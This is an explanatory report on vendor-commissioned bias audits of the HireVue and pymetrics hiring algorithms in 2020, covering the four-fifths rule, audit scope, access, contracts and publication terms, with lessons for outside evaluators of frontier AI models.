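# Vendor-commissioned audits of hiring algorithms and what they teach about evaluators chosen by AI developers

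## What a commissioned audit is and what it can show

A commissioned audit is an examination of a product by an outside party that the product's maker selects, gives access to and usually pays. The practice is newer in AI than in other trades, where companies pay accounting firms to check their books and manufacturers pay laboratories to test their goods. In 2020 two sellers of hiring software, HireVue and pymetrics, paid outsiders to audit their algorithms for bias and then used the results in their publicity. Since 2023 the companies that build the most capable AI models have let outside organizations they chose test those models. In both cases, readers have to judge what "independently audited" tells them when the audited company chose the auditor. What they can conclude often depends less on the auditor's honesty than on decisions the company makes before and after the audit.

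### Hiring algorithms and frontier models

A hiring algorithm uses data about a job applicant to estimate how well that person would do in the job. The data may come from a résumé, a questionnaire, a set of computer games or a recorded interview. Developers usually build the algorithm by giving a program records of past candidates or employees, together with some measure of success, such as performance reviews. The program finds patterns in those records and applies them to new applicants, so if managers rated women unfairly, it can learn to do the same. Employers buy these tools to hire faster and more cheaply. Alex Engler's *Auditing employment algorithms for discrimination* (Brookings, 2021) cites an industry survey in which 55% of US human resources leaders used predictive algorithms in hiring. The applicants, who number in the tens of millions by Engler's account, neither buy the tools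 nor choose them. Engler also observes that employers have trouble telling vendors apart because all of them advertise unbiased models. An outside audit therefore has commercial value in addition to the value of its findings.

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, the kind used to run chatbots and AI agents. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, include models up to a year behind the state of the art. Several of them work for organizations that test such models, so they have a stake in the subject. An outside evaluator is an organization other than the developer that tests a frontier model or reviews the developer's case that it is safe. Evaluators mostly look for dangerous capabilities, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and increasingly for bad tendencies, such as deceiving the user. The developer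 may then mention the results in a system card, a document it publishes about the model. Unlike hiring algorithms, the models in these evaluations are not scoring people, and a bad model could hurt many people who have never used it.

### Internal, commissioned and uninvited audits

In an internal audit, a company's own staff examine its system. They usually have full access to it, but the company usually doesn't publish what they find. Amazon's staff found that a résumé-screening tool discriminated against women, and the company eventually dropped it, but the public learned of this only when Reuters reported it in 2018.

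An uninvited audit is done by people who have no contract with the company, such as journalists, academics and civil-society groups. The news organization ProPublica, for example, analyzed a commercial score for predicting which defendants would reoffend, and found that it wrongly flagged Black defendants as future offenders more often than white ones. *Radical Proposal*, from the Stanford University institute HAI, argues for giving such auditors better access and says they often represent an affected group and focus on one specific harm. They can publish what they like, but they can use only what they can get from outside the company, and they sometimes risk being sued for collecting data against a website's terms of service.

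Commissioned audits fall between these. The company lets in an outside auditor, who can see things a journalist cannot and works on terms the company has agreed to.

This report uses the term "commissioned" because "third-party" can mean either that the developer invited the auditor or that nobody did. In *Who Audits the Auditors?*, Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini (2022) call internal audits "first-party" and commissioned ones "second-party", and keep "third-party" for auditors with no contractual tie to the company. Brundage and colleagues, like most people who write about frontier models, use "third-party" for any outside organization, including one under contract to the developer.

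An invitation from a company may give auditors less access than one would expect. In a survey by Costanza-Chock and colleagues, 58% of commissioned auditors reported lacking necessary access to data or technical details, compared with 50% of uninvited auditors and no internal auditors. The survey included only 16 commissioned and 11 uninvited auditors, too few to conclude that the two groups differ.

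### Three depths of access

In the shallowest type of audit, the auditor reads the company's descriptions of its methods and its own test results, and may interview staff. The auditor can then judge whether the written procedure is sound, and a good auditor will catch gaps in it, but cannot establish that anyone follows the procedure or that the company calculated its figures correctly.

An auditor can query the running system, submitting inputs and recording the outputs without seeing how the system works inside. Evaluators of frontier models call this black-box access. For a hiring tool, the auditor might submit pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's name, as researchers have long done to detect discrimination by human employers. For a frontier model, the auditor writes prompts that try to elicit dangerous help. The results are first-hand, but they cover only what the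 auditor thought to try. Brundage and colleagues estimate that a few weeks of such testing can reveal dangerous capabilities that show up under standard methods, but will miss capabilities that take skill to elicit and anything the developer sets out to hide. They found that, as of December 2025, most evaluators of frontier models had no more access than ordinary users.

Auditors have the deepest access when they get both the code and the data. They can then rerun the company's calculations, measure pass rates on real applicants, or feed the program deliberately skewed data to see whether its safeguards catch the skew. Engler would also have auditors check this material for manipulation, since the code a company hands over may differ from the code it runs.

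HireVue's auditor worked from documents and interviews, while pymetrics gave its auditors code and data in what they called a "cooperative audit". Auditors normally need the company's consent to get that much access, which is the best argument for commissioned audits and also the reason the company has so much say in them.

### The four-fifths rule

An auditor needs a standard to measure against, and hiring in the United States has a numerical one. Adverse impact occurs when a rule that looks neutral produces a substantially lower selection rate for one protected group than for another. Federal guidelines define "substantially" with the four-fifths rule, under which agencies generally treat a selection rate for any race, sex or ethnic group as evidence of adverse impact if it is less than 80% of the rate for the group with the highest rate (Code of Federal Regulations, 2024).

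The impact ratio is the lowest group's selection rate divided by the highest group's. *Description of Algorithmic Audit* (2020), by ORCAA, the consultancy HireVue hired, gives an example in which 75% of men and 70% of women pass an assessment. The ratio is 0.70/0.75 = 0.93, which is above the 0.8 threshold. If instead 60% of men and 45% of women passed, the ratio would be 0.45/0.60 = 0.75, and the assessment would fall short.

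The ratio measures practical significance, which is how large the gap is. Statistical significance is a separate matter: how easily could chance alone have produced a gap this big? HireVue answers that with a z-test, which divides the gap between two pass rates by the gap's standard error:

z = (p₁ − p₂) / √[p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two groups' pass rates, n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of people in each group, and p is the pass rate of both groups combined. At the usual 5% level, a z above 1.96 counts as significant.

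The two measures can disagree. In the failing example, 60% against 45%, a sample of 20 men and 20 women would have 12 men and nine women passing. That gives a z of about 0.95, so chance could easily explain the gap. With 200 of each, the ratio is still 0.75 but z is 3.0, which makes chance a poor explanation. In ORCAA's passing example, with 2,000 people in each group, the ratio stays at 0.93 while z rises to about 3.5. The gap is almost certainly real, but it is small enough to pass the four-fifths rule.

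A vendor therefore has to decide what to do when adverse impact is practically significant but not statistically significant, or the reverse. According to ORCAA, HireVue will not release an assessment that shows adverse impact that is significant in both senses. Where the evidence is partial or inconclusive, HireVue recommends that employers not use the assessment to disqualify candidates. It also wants at least 50 people in each group and 400 overall before it treats a ratio above 0.8 as reassuring.

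The impact ratio also depends on where the employer sets the pass mark, so it can differ among employers that use the same product. For example, two groups' scores might follow bell curves of the same width, with one group's average a fifth of a standard deviation lower. An employer that passes 75% of the higher-scoring group would then pass about 68% of the other group, for a ratio of 0.91. An employer that passes only the top 10% of the higher-scoring group would pass about 7% of the other group, for a ratio of 0.69, even though the algorithm and the scores are the same. Readers therefore can't fully interpret a ratio unless the vendor also reports the pass mark.

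The rule's legal standing is also less secure than it was in 2020. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal law on job discrimination, was still extending this approach to AI in May 2023, when its *Title VII and AI* (2023) covered how existing adverse-impact requirements may apply to AI selection tools. On June 9, 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel issued an opinion that the EEOC's guidelines are unconstitutional because they contemplate liability for unequal effects without regard to the employer's likely intent (Knappenberger, *DOJ concludes employment disparate impact rules unconstitutional*, Courthouse News Service, 2026). Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that a proposal to rescind the guidelines has gone to the White House for review. If they are rescinded, an auditor could still calculate the ratios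 but could no longer claim that a ratio above 0.8 satisfies a federal guideline.

### Seven decisions that belong to the client

A company can shape an audit a good deal without altering a finding, and without the auditor shading one. It does so through these decisions:

1. Choice of auditor: who examines the product, and whom the company passes over.
2. Scope: the products, questions and standards that the audit covers, and those that it leaves out.
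3. Standard: the test that decides whether a given result is good or bad.
4. Access: the documents, systems, data and staff that the auditor may see, and for how long.
5. Payment: who pays the auditor, how much and when, and whether more work may follow.
6. Publication: whether the report comes out, when, and with what removed.
7. Publicity: how the company describes the audit to customers, journalists and the public.

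Scope is probably the most powerful of these, because a narrow scope can mislead even when every finding is true. Suppose a vendor sells ten models and three of them fail the four-fifths rule. An auditor who tests one model at random will see it pass seven times in ten. An auditor who tests five at random will see all five pass only about one time in twelve. If the vendor picks the model, it can pick one that passes every time, and the result is then no evidence about the other nine. These numbers are invented, but Engler notes that a vendor may produce hundreds or thousands of models a year, too many to audit one by one, and recommends random samples for that reason. Brundage and colleagues describe the same problem, which they call portfolio blindness, for frontier developers, which run internal and customized versions alongside the flagship model.

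An audit's scope also depends on whether there is a clear standard to test against. The AI Now Institute (2023), a research group critical of the industry's enthusiasm for audits, argues that where the law leaves the harm undefined, whoever conducts the audit can limit it to the issues that threaten them least. Hiring at least has the four-fifths rule, but frontier models have no generally accepted criteria, so evaluators often can test only against the developer's own safety policy. Brundage and colleagues point out that these policies often set a very high threshold for unacceptable risk.

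Critics raise payment first, and the obvious remedy is a fee that does not depend on the result. This helps only partly, because an auditor who lives on such contracts knows that the client can hire someone else next year. Even an evaluator of frontier models that takes no fee needs the developer's permission to test the next model. Paying auditors from another source would make them less dependent on the companies they audit, but someone would have to provide the money. Brundage and colleagues estimate that even a limited audit of one frontier system would cost roughly $300,000 to $600,000.

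Publication depends heavily on the choice of auditor. Cathy O'Neil, who runs ORCAA, told Costanza-Chock and colleagues that she could not demand disclosure because clients would simply not hire her. Their survey suggests that this is normal. Of the 43 auditors they asked for a link to their work, only seven supplied any documentation and four supplied results. Several blamed confidentiality agreements. An intermediate arrangement, publication review, gives the developer the right to read an evaluator's report before release and to ask for changes, redactions or delay. Some of that is reasonable, since a report on a model's skill with biological weapons should not teach readers how to make them. But a reader who sees only the redacted version cannot tell whether the missing details were dangerous or merely embarrassing to the developer.

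Most people first hear of an audit through publicity, which comes after the auditor's work is over. Unless the contract gives the auditor a say in the wording, the main check on a press release is readers who have seen the full report, and the client may control who can see it.

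## The HireVue audit of 2020

HireVue, a company in Utah, sells software that records job applicants by webcam as they answer a fixed set of interview questions. Employers can choose to have an algorithm score the answers. In 2019 the scoring drew on applicants' faces and voices as well as their words. That year, a HireVue executive said facial analysis could account for 10% to 30% of a score, according to VentureBeat's *What algorithm auditing startups need to succeed*.

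### The complaint to the Federal Trade Commission

On November 6, 2019, the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy group in Washington, asked the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to investigate HireVue for unfair and deceptive practices. HireVue told candidates that it did not use facial recognition, meaning that it did not try to identify anyone. In its *Complaint and Request for Investigation, Injunction, and Other Relief* (2019), EPIC argued that this was deceptive because the FTC applies the term to any technology that analyzes facial geometry to predict expression or emotion, which HireVue's did.

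EPIC also accused HireVue of unfairness, alleging that it scored people with secret algorithms they could neither understand nor challenge. EPIC said the company had not ensured that the scores were accurate, reliable or valid, or shown that they were free of bias. (A score is valid if it measures what it is supposed to measure.) EPIC wanted the FTC to halt the scoring and make HireVue publish its algorithm.

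EPIC said that 700 companies relied on the assessments, which was probably an overestimate. The Washington Post's *Rights group files federal complaint against AI-hiring firm HireVue* (2019) reported that more than 100 used the AI-driven version. HireVue's chief executive, Kevin Parker, later said that only about 20% of customers used the predictive scoring (Kahn, 2021, *HireVue drops facial monitoring amid A.I. algorithm audit*). Even so, employers had used the scoring on more than a million candidates.

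The FTC told Bloomberg Law that it had received the complaint and would not comment further. EPIC's page on the case, *In re HireVue*, lists no investigation, settlement or order. If the complaint had an effect, it was through bad publicity. Seven weeks after EPIC filed the complaint, HireVue said it was choosing an independent auditor (Ray, 2019, *As Algorithms Battle Biases*).

HireVue also stopped using facial analysis. It dates the decision to March 2020 and says that better language analysis had made the visual data redundant (SHRM's *HireVue Discontinues Facial Analysis Screening*). Zuloaga, its chief data scientist, told Kahn that nonverbal data usually contributed about 0.25% of a model's predictive power, and 4% for jobs with a lot of customer contact. Parker admitted in Wired's *Job Screening Service Halts Facial Analysis of Applicants* (2021) that public outcry played a part in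 the decision. EPIC (2021) objected that HireVue would keep analyzing speech, intonation and behavior. HireVue later decided to stop analyzing vocal tone too.

HireVue chose O'Neil Risk Consulting and Algorithmic Auditing (ORCAA) as its auditor. Cathy O'Neil, a mathematician and well-known critic of products like HireVue's, founded ORCAA in 2016, the year she published *Weapons of Math Destruction*, a book about the damage that algorithms do. In *Lawmakers should provide rule-based descriptions*, an AlgorithmWatch interview from before the audit, she said that her clients tended to have thoughtful algorithms and that the makers of the really destructive ones would never hire her.

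### One use case

ORCAA did the work in April and May 2020 and dated its report December 15. The audit covered HireVue's pre-built assessments as employers use them to hire early-career candidates, including on college campuses. Candidates answer questions on video and play psychometric games, short computer games meant to measure mental abilities and traits. Algorithms turn the results into scores for eight competencies, including communication, adaptability and cognitive ability. The employer ranks the candidates by these scores, invites the top group to an in-person interview and rejects the bottom group. A human reviewer looks at the rest.

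The audit did not cover custom assessments, which HireVue builds to predict an outcome the employer specifies, such as sales, length of stay or performance reviews. This was a big omission because a custom model can learn from the opinions of the employer's own managers, including their prejudices, whereas the video models in a pre-built assessment predict the scores trained human reviewers would give. Alex Engler of Brookings concluded that the audit had missed the types of models most likely to show bias.

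ORCAA says it encouraged HireVue to choose a "challenging" use case that would raise hard questions about fairness, because complex examples teach more. It also warned that the case was not necessarily common or representative of HireVue's business. In The Markup's *Can Auditing Eliminate Bias from Algorithms?* (2021), however, Zuloaga said ORCAA had asked for a single use case, and HireVue had worked with ORCAA to choose a "representative" one that overlapped substantially with what most candidates go through. Perhaps both descriptions are partly true, since different assessments can share questions and games. But ORCAA didn't say how many employers or candidates were involved, so readers can't check how typical or challenging the case was.

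Jacob Appel, ORCAA's chief strategist, defended the audit's narrow scope in TechTarget's *Why algorithmic auditing can't fully cope with AI bias in hiring*. He said the team wanted a case it could explore exhaustively, and that if an audit feels too narrow, the answer may be to audit other contexts too. This is a reasonable way to study fairness, which depends on how an employer uses a score. But it helps someone applying through a custom assessment less, because nothing obliged HireVue to commission the other audits.

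ORCAA also took a narrow view of validity. It asked whether the models accurately predict the scores candidates would have received from trained reviewers or on psychometric tests, and concluded that they do, but gave no figure. The models could agree with reviewers even if the reviewers couldn't tell who would be good at the job. HireVue assigned the question of validity to a different firm, Landers Workforce Science, according to HR Brew's *What does an “audit” for bias in automated hiring tech really mean?* (2022). Of EPIC's main charges, ORCAA's audit therefore addressed bias but mostly did not address validity or secrecy.

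### The four steps

ORCAA describes its audit as an extended conversation that it helped run and document. In the first step, preparation, it defined the use case and read background documents from HireVue.

It then interviewed stakeholders, meaning anyone the algorithm affects, and asked how the algorithm could fail and what that would mean for them. Inside HireVue it spoke to teams such as data science, industrial-organizational psychology (the psychology of work), legal and product. Outside, it spoke to:

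- Integrate Advisors, representing neuro-atypical candidates, such as autistic people;
- Jopwell and re:work, representing minority candidates;
- one HireVue client, for the employers' view;
- one researcher in AI fairness.

Most software audits would not have included half of these people. But the list omits EPIC and includes candidates only through organizations that speak for them, although Zuloaga told The Markup that ORCAA had interviewed job candidates. One of those organizations, Integrate Advisors, had already reviewed HireVue's interview questions for wording that might confuse neuro-atypical people.

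The third step was the Ethical Matrix, a grid with a row for each group of stakeholders and a column for each concern. ORCAA adapted it from a framework by the bioethicist Ben Mepham, as its staff explain in *Auditing Algorithmic Risk* in MIT Sloan Management Review. Each cell records how much one concern matters to one group. The auditors weigh how likely the harm is, how many people it would hurt and how badly, and color the cell. Red means someone could suffer grave harm or the algorithm breaks a hard constraint such as a law, yellow means some ethical worry, and green means none.

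The version of the article in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East gives the example of a payments company whose algorithm blocks suspicious transactions and freezes the customer's account. A false alarm is a major problem for the customer and a moderate concern for the company. A missed fraud hurts the company but doesn't matter to honest customers. A single accuracy figure would hide this conflict, while the matrix shows it to whoever has to decide which error to tolerate.

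HireVue and ORCAA discussed the matrix and together picked out the concerns that would be a "dealbreaker" for some stakeholder or would threaten the whole algorithm. ORCAA's report includes the four resulting areas of concern but not the completed matrix, so readers can't see which concerns were ranked lower or who wanted them ranked that way.

In the last step, remediation planning, ORCAA met with HireVue's experts and read documents on how the company prepares, validates and tests its algorithms. ORCAA and HireVue then drew up lists of tasks for HireVue.

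### Who ran the tests

HR Brew reports that, besides the reading and interviewing, the auditors tried the game-based platform as candidates would. Neither that account nor ORCAA's own describes the auditors running their own statistical tests on applicants' data or giving the models test cases to see how they would be scored. The Markup found that ORCAA did not examine the code or the algorithms' training data.

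HireVue says that ORCAA did not lack access. According to Zuloaga, ORCAA asked for several specific analyses of the data and models, and HireVue's own scientists supplied all of them. If so, the audit was limited by ORCAA's method and not by a refusal from HireVue, although HireVue had chosen an auditor with that method. *Dealing with High Impact AI* (O'Neil, 2023) describes measuring stakeholders' concerns as part of making an Ethical Matrix. In this audit, HireVue itself seems to have done the measuring.

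Frida Polli, then chief executive of HireVue's competitor pymetrics, said of the audit that "nobody confirmed anything". Polli had a rival audit to promote, and the remark is too harsh on the interviews, which did turn up new problems. But it is fair about the numbers, because ORCAA published no impact ratio for any HireVue assessment. Parker, also in TechTarget, defended the audit by saying that lines of code matter less than showing how HireVue had thought through the effects on stakeholders. He may be right about code, since an auditor can measure bias without reading any, but the auditor does need the scores and the demographic data.

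### Rules for releasing a model, and accents

ORCAA's first finding was that the assessments "work as advertised with regard to fairness and bias issues". It also reported that HireVue ensures every assessment meets the main legal standard for race, ethnicity, gender and age. ORCAA supported this mostly by describing procedures that HireVue had in place before the audit began.

HireVue samples its training data so that groups are well represented. It tests each variable in a model for correlation with race, gender and age, and removes those that are highly correlated with one of these but not very predictive of the job-related outcome. A variable that is highly correlated with race but predicts well can therefore pass this check. HireVue says its model-building method also penalizes inputs that cause adverse impact, which would catch some of these variables.

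Finished models must then pass HireVue's test for adverse impact, which allows some discretion in judging practical significance. An impact ratio "slightly" below 0.8 counts as inconclusive if two other measures fall within set ranges. The odds ratio, which compares the two groups' odds of passing, should be between 0.7 and 1.4. Cohen's h, which measures the distance between two percentages, should be under 0.2.

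If 20% of one group passes and 15.5% of another, the impact ratio is 0.775, which fails the four-fifths rule. The odds ratio is about 0.73 and Cohen's h about 0.12, so HireVue could call the evidence inconclusive no matter how many candidates it had tested. ORCAA does not say how far below 0.8 still counts as "slightly". HireVue could then release the assessment with its usual recommendation against disqualifying anyone, and would monitor it, try to reduce the gap or gather more data. In the use case that ORCAA audited, employers disqualify the lowest-ranked candidates, so the effect on candidates depends largely on whether employers follow the recommendation, which ORCAA does not report.

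An accent can lower a candidate's score if the software mistranscribes the answer and the algorithm scores the wrong words. By December 2020 HireVue had compared native and non-native speakers of English, but ORCAA did not publish the result. HireVue had not looked at regional accents, and it was still working with a transcription vendor to study how accents affect scores. With these questions unresolved, it seems premature to say that the assessments work as advertised on bias, unless the statement covers only the groups HireVue had already tested. Zuloaga later told TechTarget that transcription had improved enough to cope with heavy accents.

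There was even less evidence on disability, religion and national origin, because employers often don't collect the data. The audit therefore relied on interviews with stakeholders, who raised concerns about speech disorders and unfamiliarity with app-style games. Among other steps, HireVue planned to encourage candidates to ask the employer about accommodations before starting. Accommodations were still in dispute in March 2025, when the ACLU of Colorado filed a complaint on behalf of a deaf Indigenous woman who had applied for a promotion at Intuit, according to ClassAction.org's *AI Job Screening, Interview & Hiring Lawsuits*. The complaint alleges that she asked for human captioning in her HireVue interview, did not get it, and later received feedback advising her to "practice active listening".

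### Short answers and human review

The most instructive finding concerns what HireVue calls thresholding, in which the software checks that a video answer has enough content before the algorithm scores it. If the candidate is inaudible or the clip is very short, the software sets the application aside for a human reviewer. HireVue had introduced this check out of concern that algorithmic scoring of answers with little content could disadvantage some groups.

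About 5% of videos went to human review this way. An analysis prompted by the audit found that the rate differed by ethnicity, and HireVue traced much of the difference to very short answers, such as "I don't know", which minority candidates gave more often. HireVue then checked that its training data had enough short answers to score them accurately, and began scoring them by algorithm. ORCAA reports that this closed the gap in human review rates.

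The gap was almost certain to close, because if short answers no longer go to a human, differences in who gives them can't affect who gets human review. But candidates are better off only if the algorithm treats them better than the reviewers did.

For example, suppose that 80 of 1,000 candidates in one group and 40 of 1,000 in another give very short answers. Human reviewers would advance 30% of them, or 24 and 12 people, while the algorithm, with so little content to reward, advances 5%, or four and two. The gap in review rates, which was 8% against 4%, is gone, but the first group has lost 20 places and the second only ten. If half of each group advanced before the change, the pass rates are now 48% and 49%, for an impact ratio of 0.98, which easily passes the four-fifths rule. These numbers are invented, and if the algorithm were more generous than the reviewers, the first group would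 gain more. To find out which group benefits, HireVue would have to compare how the same candidates fare under each method, broken down by ethnicity, and ORCAA reports no such comparison.

One argument for the change is that human reviewers have biases of their own, and scoring everyone the same way is at least consistent. If the training data did include plenty of short answers, the algorithm may score them about as trained reviewers would. But Kahn reports that the system had difficulty scoring such answers, and ORCAA gives no accuracy figure for them after the change. HireVue had removed the safeguard for these candidates, which brought back the risk it was meant to prevent.

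The reason the answers were short also matters. O'Neil and her colleagues argue elsewhere that a gap between groups is unfair when it remains among equally qualified people, and that deciding which factors count as qualifications is a matter of ethics and policy, not mathematics. A low score is fair to a candidate who says "I don't know" because they don't know, but not to a capable candidate who says little because talking to software is uncomfortable. Zuloaga told Kahn that some groups may be less comfortable than others with a machine interviewing and assessing them. A follow-up question such as "Could you say more?" would help to separate the two cases, and HireVue was considering one. By December 2020 HireVue had closed the measured gap, but the published evidence does not show that this made the process fairer.

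### ORCAA's caveats and the case for the audit

ORCAA accepted HireVue's account of the status of the remediation steps and did not verify it. This includes the thresholding fix, so the statement that the gap has closed rests on HireVue's word. Stakeholders had also worried that a breach could expose candidates' videos, but ORCAA accepted HireVue's assurances about data security because cybersecurity is not its expertise. ORCAA asked readers not to treat its "areas of concern" as looming risks or as failures to meet an agreed standard, since they came from listening to stakeholders.

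ORCAA ended by praising its client, writing that pursuing an audit voluntarily and acting on the findings is evidence that HireVue cares about fairness. Volunteering is some evidence of that, but one would also expect it from a company with a complaint pending at the FTC, and ORCAA had not verified that HireVue acted on the findings.

Still, the audit probably did some good. ORCAA lists 20 remediation steps. Six were done or under way before the audit, HireVue had finished four more by December 2020, five were in progress and five were only planned. The four that HireVue finished concerned the scoring of short answers, making scores less sensitive to arbitrary word choices ("soda" or "pop"), clearer instructions, and free practice assessments through colleges. None came from ORCAA's list on bias in scores, which it considered a key risk. HireVue might have done some of this anyway, but ORCAA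 credits the audit with prompting the analysis that found the thresholding gap, which nobody seems to have been looking for before. Even Engler allows that the audit may have helped HireVue improve.

In the interviews, stakeholders also asked about people who can't or won't take a HireVue assessment. HireVue found suggestive evidence in its historical data that some groups are more likely to give up partway, though the data could not show who had left before starting. It planned a survey of job-seekers to learn more. People who never finish have no score, so an auditor who checked only the scores would probably have missed them.

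## The pymetrics audit of 2020

HireVue's competitor pymetrics let its auditors read its source code and experiment with it. Founded in 2013, pymetrics screened job applicants with online games and claimed to release only models that met the four-fifths rule. In March 2020 it signed a contract with Northeastern University in Boston, where a team of computer scientists checked that claim over the summer.

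Christo Wilson led the team, which had already audited algorithms at companies such as Google, Uber and Amazon. In *Auditing the pymetrics Model Generation Process*, Wilson, Mislove and colleagues thought their "cooperative audit" might be the first of its kind to be publicly documented.

### How pymetrics built and tested a model

*Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms* (Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues, 2021), a later paper with four co-authors from pymetrics, describes how the company built a model. An employer first had some of its best performers in a job, usually 50 to 100 people, play 12 short games adapted from psychological research. The software derived 64 measurements, called traits, from how each person played. A program then compared these employees, the "in group", with an "out group" of past players who stood in for likely applicants, to find which traits set the employees apart.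 Applicants played the same games, and the model scored them by how closely they resembled the in group. Scores at or above the 70th percentile were normally labelled "highly recommended", scores between the 50th and 70th "recommended", and lower scores "not recommended".

Before releasing a model, pymetrics tested it on a third set of people, the "bias group". This typically contained more than 10,000 past players who had volunteered their race and gender, with equal proportions from each demographic group. The software searched combinations of traits for a model that predicted well and kept the impact ratio among these players at 0.8 or more at both the 50th and 70th percentile pass marks. If it found none, pymetrics went back to the employer to reconsider which employees to use as examples.

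### The contract

Few commissioned auditors disclose as much as Wilson, who posted the contract, work plan, budget and final report on his web page *Algorithm Audits*, where readers can check the terms.

Under the contract, pymetrics paid Northeastern University $104,465 in three installments of about $34,800. The first was due at signing, the second on April 30, 2020, and the third within 30 days of the project's end on July 31. The university received the money as a research grant, so the auditors did not work for pymetrics as private contractors. They had considered doing the audit for free, but worried that this would set a precedent excluding auditors who need the income.

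Wilson and colleagues wrote in their summary that pymetrics had made all payments "up-front", but the body of their report describes installments over the project period, which fits the contract better. The final report was due within 60 days of the project's end, a month after the last payment, and the auditors say they had all the money before they delivered their findings. The discrepancy is minor because the fee did not depend on the result either way, but the summary alone gives a slightly more favorable picture of the arrangement than the contract supports.

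Either side could end the contract on 90 days' notice. The project was to last only about four months, so pymetrics would have had to give notice by early May to cut it short. By the time the team was testing the software that summer, pymetrics could no longer use this clause to end the audit early if it disliked the findings.

Wilson also had to sign a non-compete agreement before he could see the code, promising not to work for any competitor of pymetrics. This protected the company's secrets, but the contract has no clause to address the risk that an auditor might judge a company leniently because it could hire him later.

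The contract gave pymetrics a limited right to review publications. The university had to send the company any proposed publication at least 30 days in advance, and pymetrics could have its proprietary information removed or ask for up to 30 more days to file a patent application. It could not edit the text or limit circulation in any other way, and the university kept final editorial control. The definition of proprietary information excluded anything the audit itself produced, so pymetrics could not suppress a bad result by calling it a trade secret. The company had one section removed, a detailed account of how it trained its models, and the 2021 paper contains a less detailed version.

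If the auditors had negative findings, pymetrics could start fixing the problems during those 30 days and have the fixes recorded in the report beside the findings. Wilson and colleagues borrowed the idea from cybersecurity, where researchers give a company time to repair a flaw before publishing it. The analogy is imperfect because early news of a security flaw helps attackers, whereas nobody can do much harm with the news that a hiring model is biased, and the applicants it rejects might want to know at once. Still, applicants benefit if the company fixes the model quickly, and the clause did not let pymetrics hide negative findings.

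The terms on data deletion were less conspicuous but may have mattered more. The team had to delete pymetrics' data within 24 hours of July 31 and could not use it for anything else, even to continue the same project. Pymetrics had good reason to be strict, because the data described real people. But the report includes customer figures up to October 2020, so if the parties kept to the schedule, the team was still writing months after it had deleted the data. By then it could not have run a new test to answer a question, and outsiders cannot rerun the old ones.

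### What pymetrics knew in advance

A company that knows what an auditor will test can prepare for it. Wilson and colleagues wrote in their summary that they had not told pymetrics their methods or specific questions in advance. They later qualified this by saying that pymetrics knew the audit would evaluate how it trained and tested models, and might use fake data.

Under the work plan attached to the contract with Northeastern University, the university would check that every model ready for release had an impact ratio of at least 0.8 for racial and gender groups, and that pymetrics did not release models that fell short. The university would also experiment with synthetic training data, such as samples made up of 100% or 90% white men. So pymetrics knew both the standard and the auditors' main approach months before testing began.

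Pymetrics's advance knowledge of the tests probably did little harm. The audit used a standard the company already claimed to meet, and a warning would not change the results of software that really applied it. A dishonest company could have prepared special code for the auditors, but it could have done that without knowing which tests they planned. As a partial check, after finishing its analysis, the team watched a pymetrics data scientist train, test and release a model, and found that the process matched the one it had studied. The team still lists the company's good faith among its assumptions.

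During the audit, the team asked only general questions and did not explain why it wanted particular data or technical help. But it had agreed to do all its analysis on a virtual machine that pymetrics set up, so its secrecy depended partly on pymetrics not looking. The auditors report that the company did not try to find out how the testing was going. A study of missing data, which the work plan does not mention, came closest to being a surprise for pymetrics.

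### What the auditors agreed not to question

Before they started, Wilson and colleagues agreed to accept several of the company's choices:

- the four-fifths rule as the standard of fairness, and the impact ratio as the way to measure it;
- the racial, ethnic and gender groups that pymetrics compared;
- the decision not to compare combinations of these, such as Black men or Asian women;
- the practice of testing for bias only after training a model.

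Most of this was defensible. Federal regulators had proposed the rule and the ratio. Methods that correct bias before or during training need demographic information about everyone in the training data, and employers may not want to share that information about their own staff.

The decision about combinations is harder to defend, because a model can pass on race and pass on gender while treating one combination much worse than another. Suppose 100 white men, 100 white women, 100 Black men and 100 Black women apply for a job, with these results:

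| Applicants who pass | Men | Women | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 60 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 110 of 200 (55%) |
| Black | 50 of 100 | 40 of 100 | 90 of 200 (45%) |
| Total | 110 of 200 (55%) | 90 of 200 (45%) | 200 of 400 (50%) |

The impact ratios for race and gender are both 0.45/0.55 = 0.82, so the model meets the four-fifths rule on each. But 40% of Black women pass, compared with 60% of white men, for a ratio of 0.67. The gaps by race and by gender are of borderline statistical significance (z = 2.0), and pymetrics' written procedures included significance tests, so an analyst might have looked further. The gap between Black women and white men is clearly significant (z = 2.8), but an audit with this scope would never have calculated it.

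According to the auditors, the EEOC does not consider combinations of traits, such as race and gender, to be protected groups. In the 2021 paper, Wilson and colleagues add that pymetrics was interested in exploring these combinations but saw a legal risk in choosing a less accurate model to meet a standard that no regulator had set, because someone might have grounds to challenge the choice. That risk is a reason not to select models by their intersectional ratios, but it is a weaker reason not to calculate the ratios, since calculating them would not have changed any model. A company might still prefer not to calculate them, because if it found a gap, it would have to decide what to do about it.

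Figures for combinations of race and sex came out three years later, after New York City began to require them. BABL AI's *Summary of Bias Audit Results* (2023) covers applications from 2022 to employers with a presence in the city. The lowest ratio by race alone is 0.915, for Black applicants, and the lowest for a combination is 0.871, for Asian women measured against white women. The gaps widened, as in the example, but the ratios stayed above 0.8. This evidence is limited because the company ran the test itself and pooled all the employers, so a bad ratio at one of them could disappear in the total.

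### What else they left out

The auditors did not examine whether the games are valid, or whether people who score well go on to do the job well. Wilson and colleagues considered this beyond their expertise as computer scientists. This is a large gap, because a selection method can satisfy the four-fifths rule without predicting who will do the job well. Choosing applicants by coin toss, for example, would produce an impact ratio close to 1.

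The auditors report that one client's model would score a randomly chosen top performer above a randomly chosen comparison player about 72% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. But this measures only how well the model identifies people who resemble the client's current top performers, not whether applicants with the same traits will perform better. The auditors saw a confidential presentation on the games' validity and urged pymetrics to publish the results.

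The auditors also made no statement about customized models. For a client, pymetrics might add or remove traits, change the groups it compared, or replace the four-fifths rule with a different criterion. An employer with a customized model therefore could not rely on the audit unless it knew that the changes had not altered the bias test. The auditors do not report how many clients this affected.

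Two smaller omissions turned out to matter. The team did not audit the company's annual re-testing of models already in use, and it had no data from four new numerical and logical reasoning games that clients could add. The auditors argued that any model with the new games would still have to pass the bias test. The code they read does require this, but they could not say how often such models passed or by how much.

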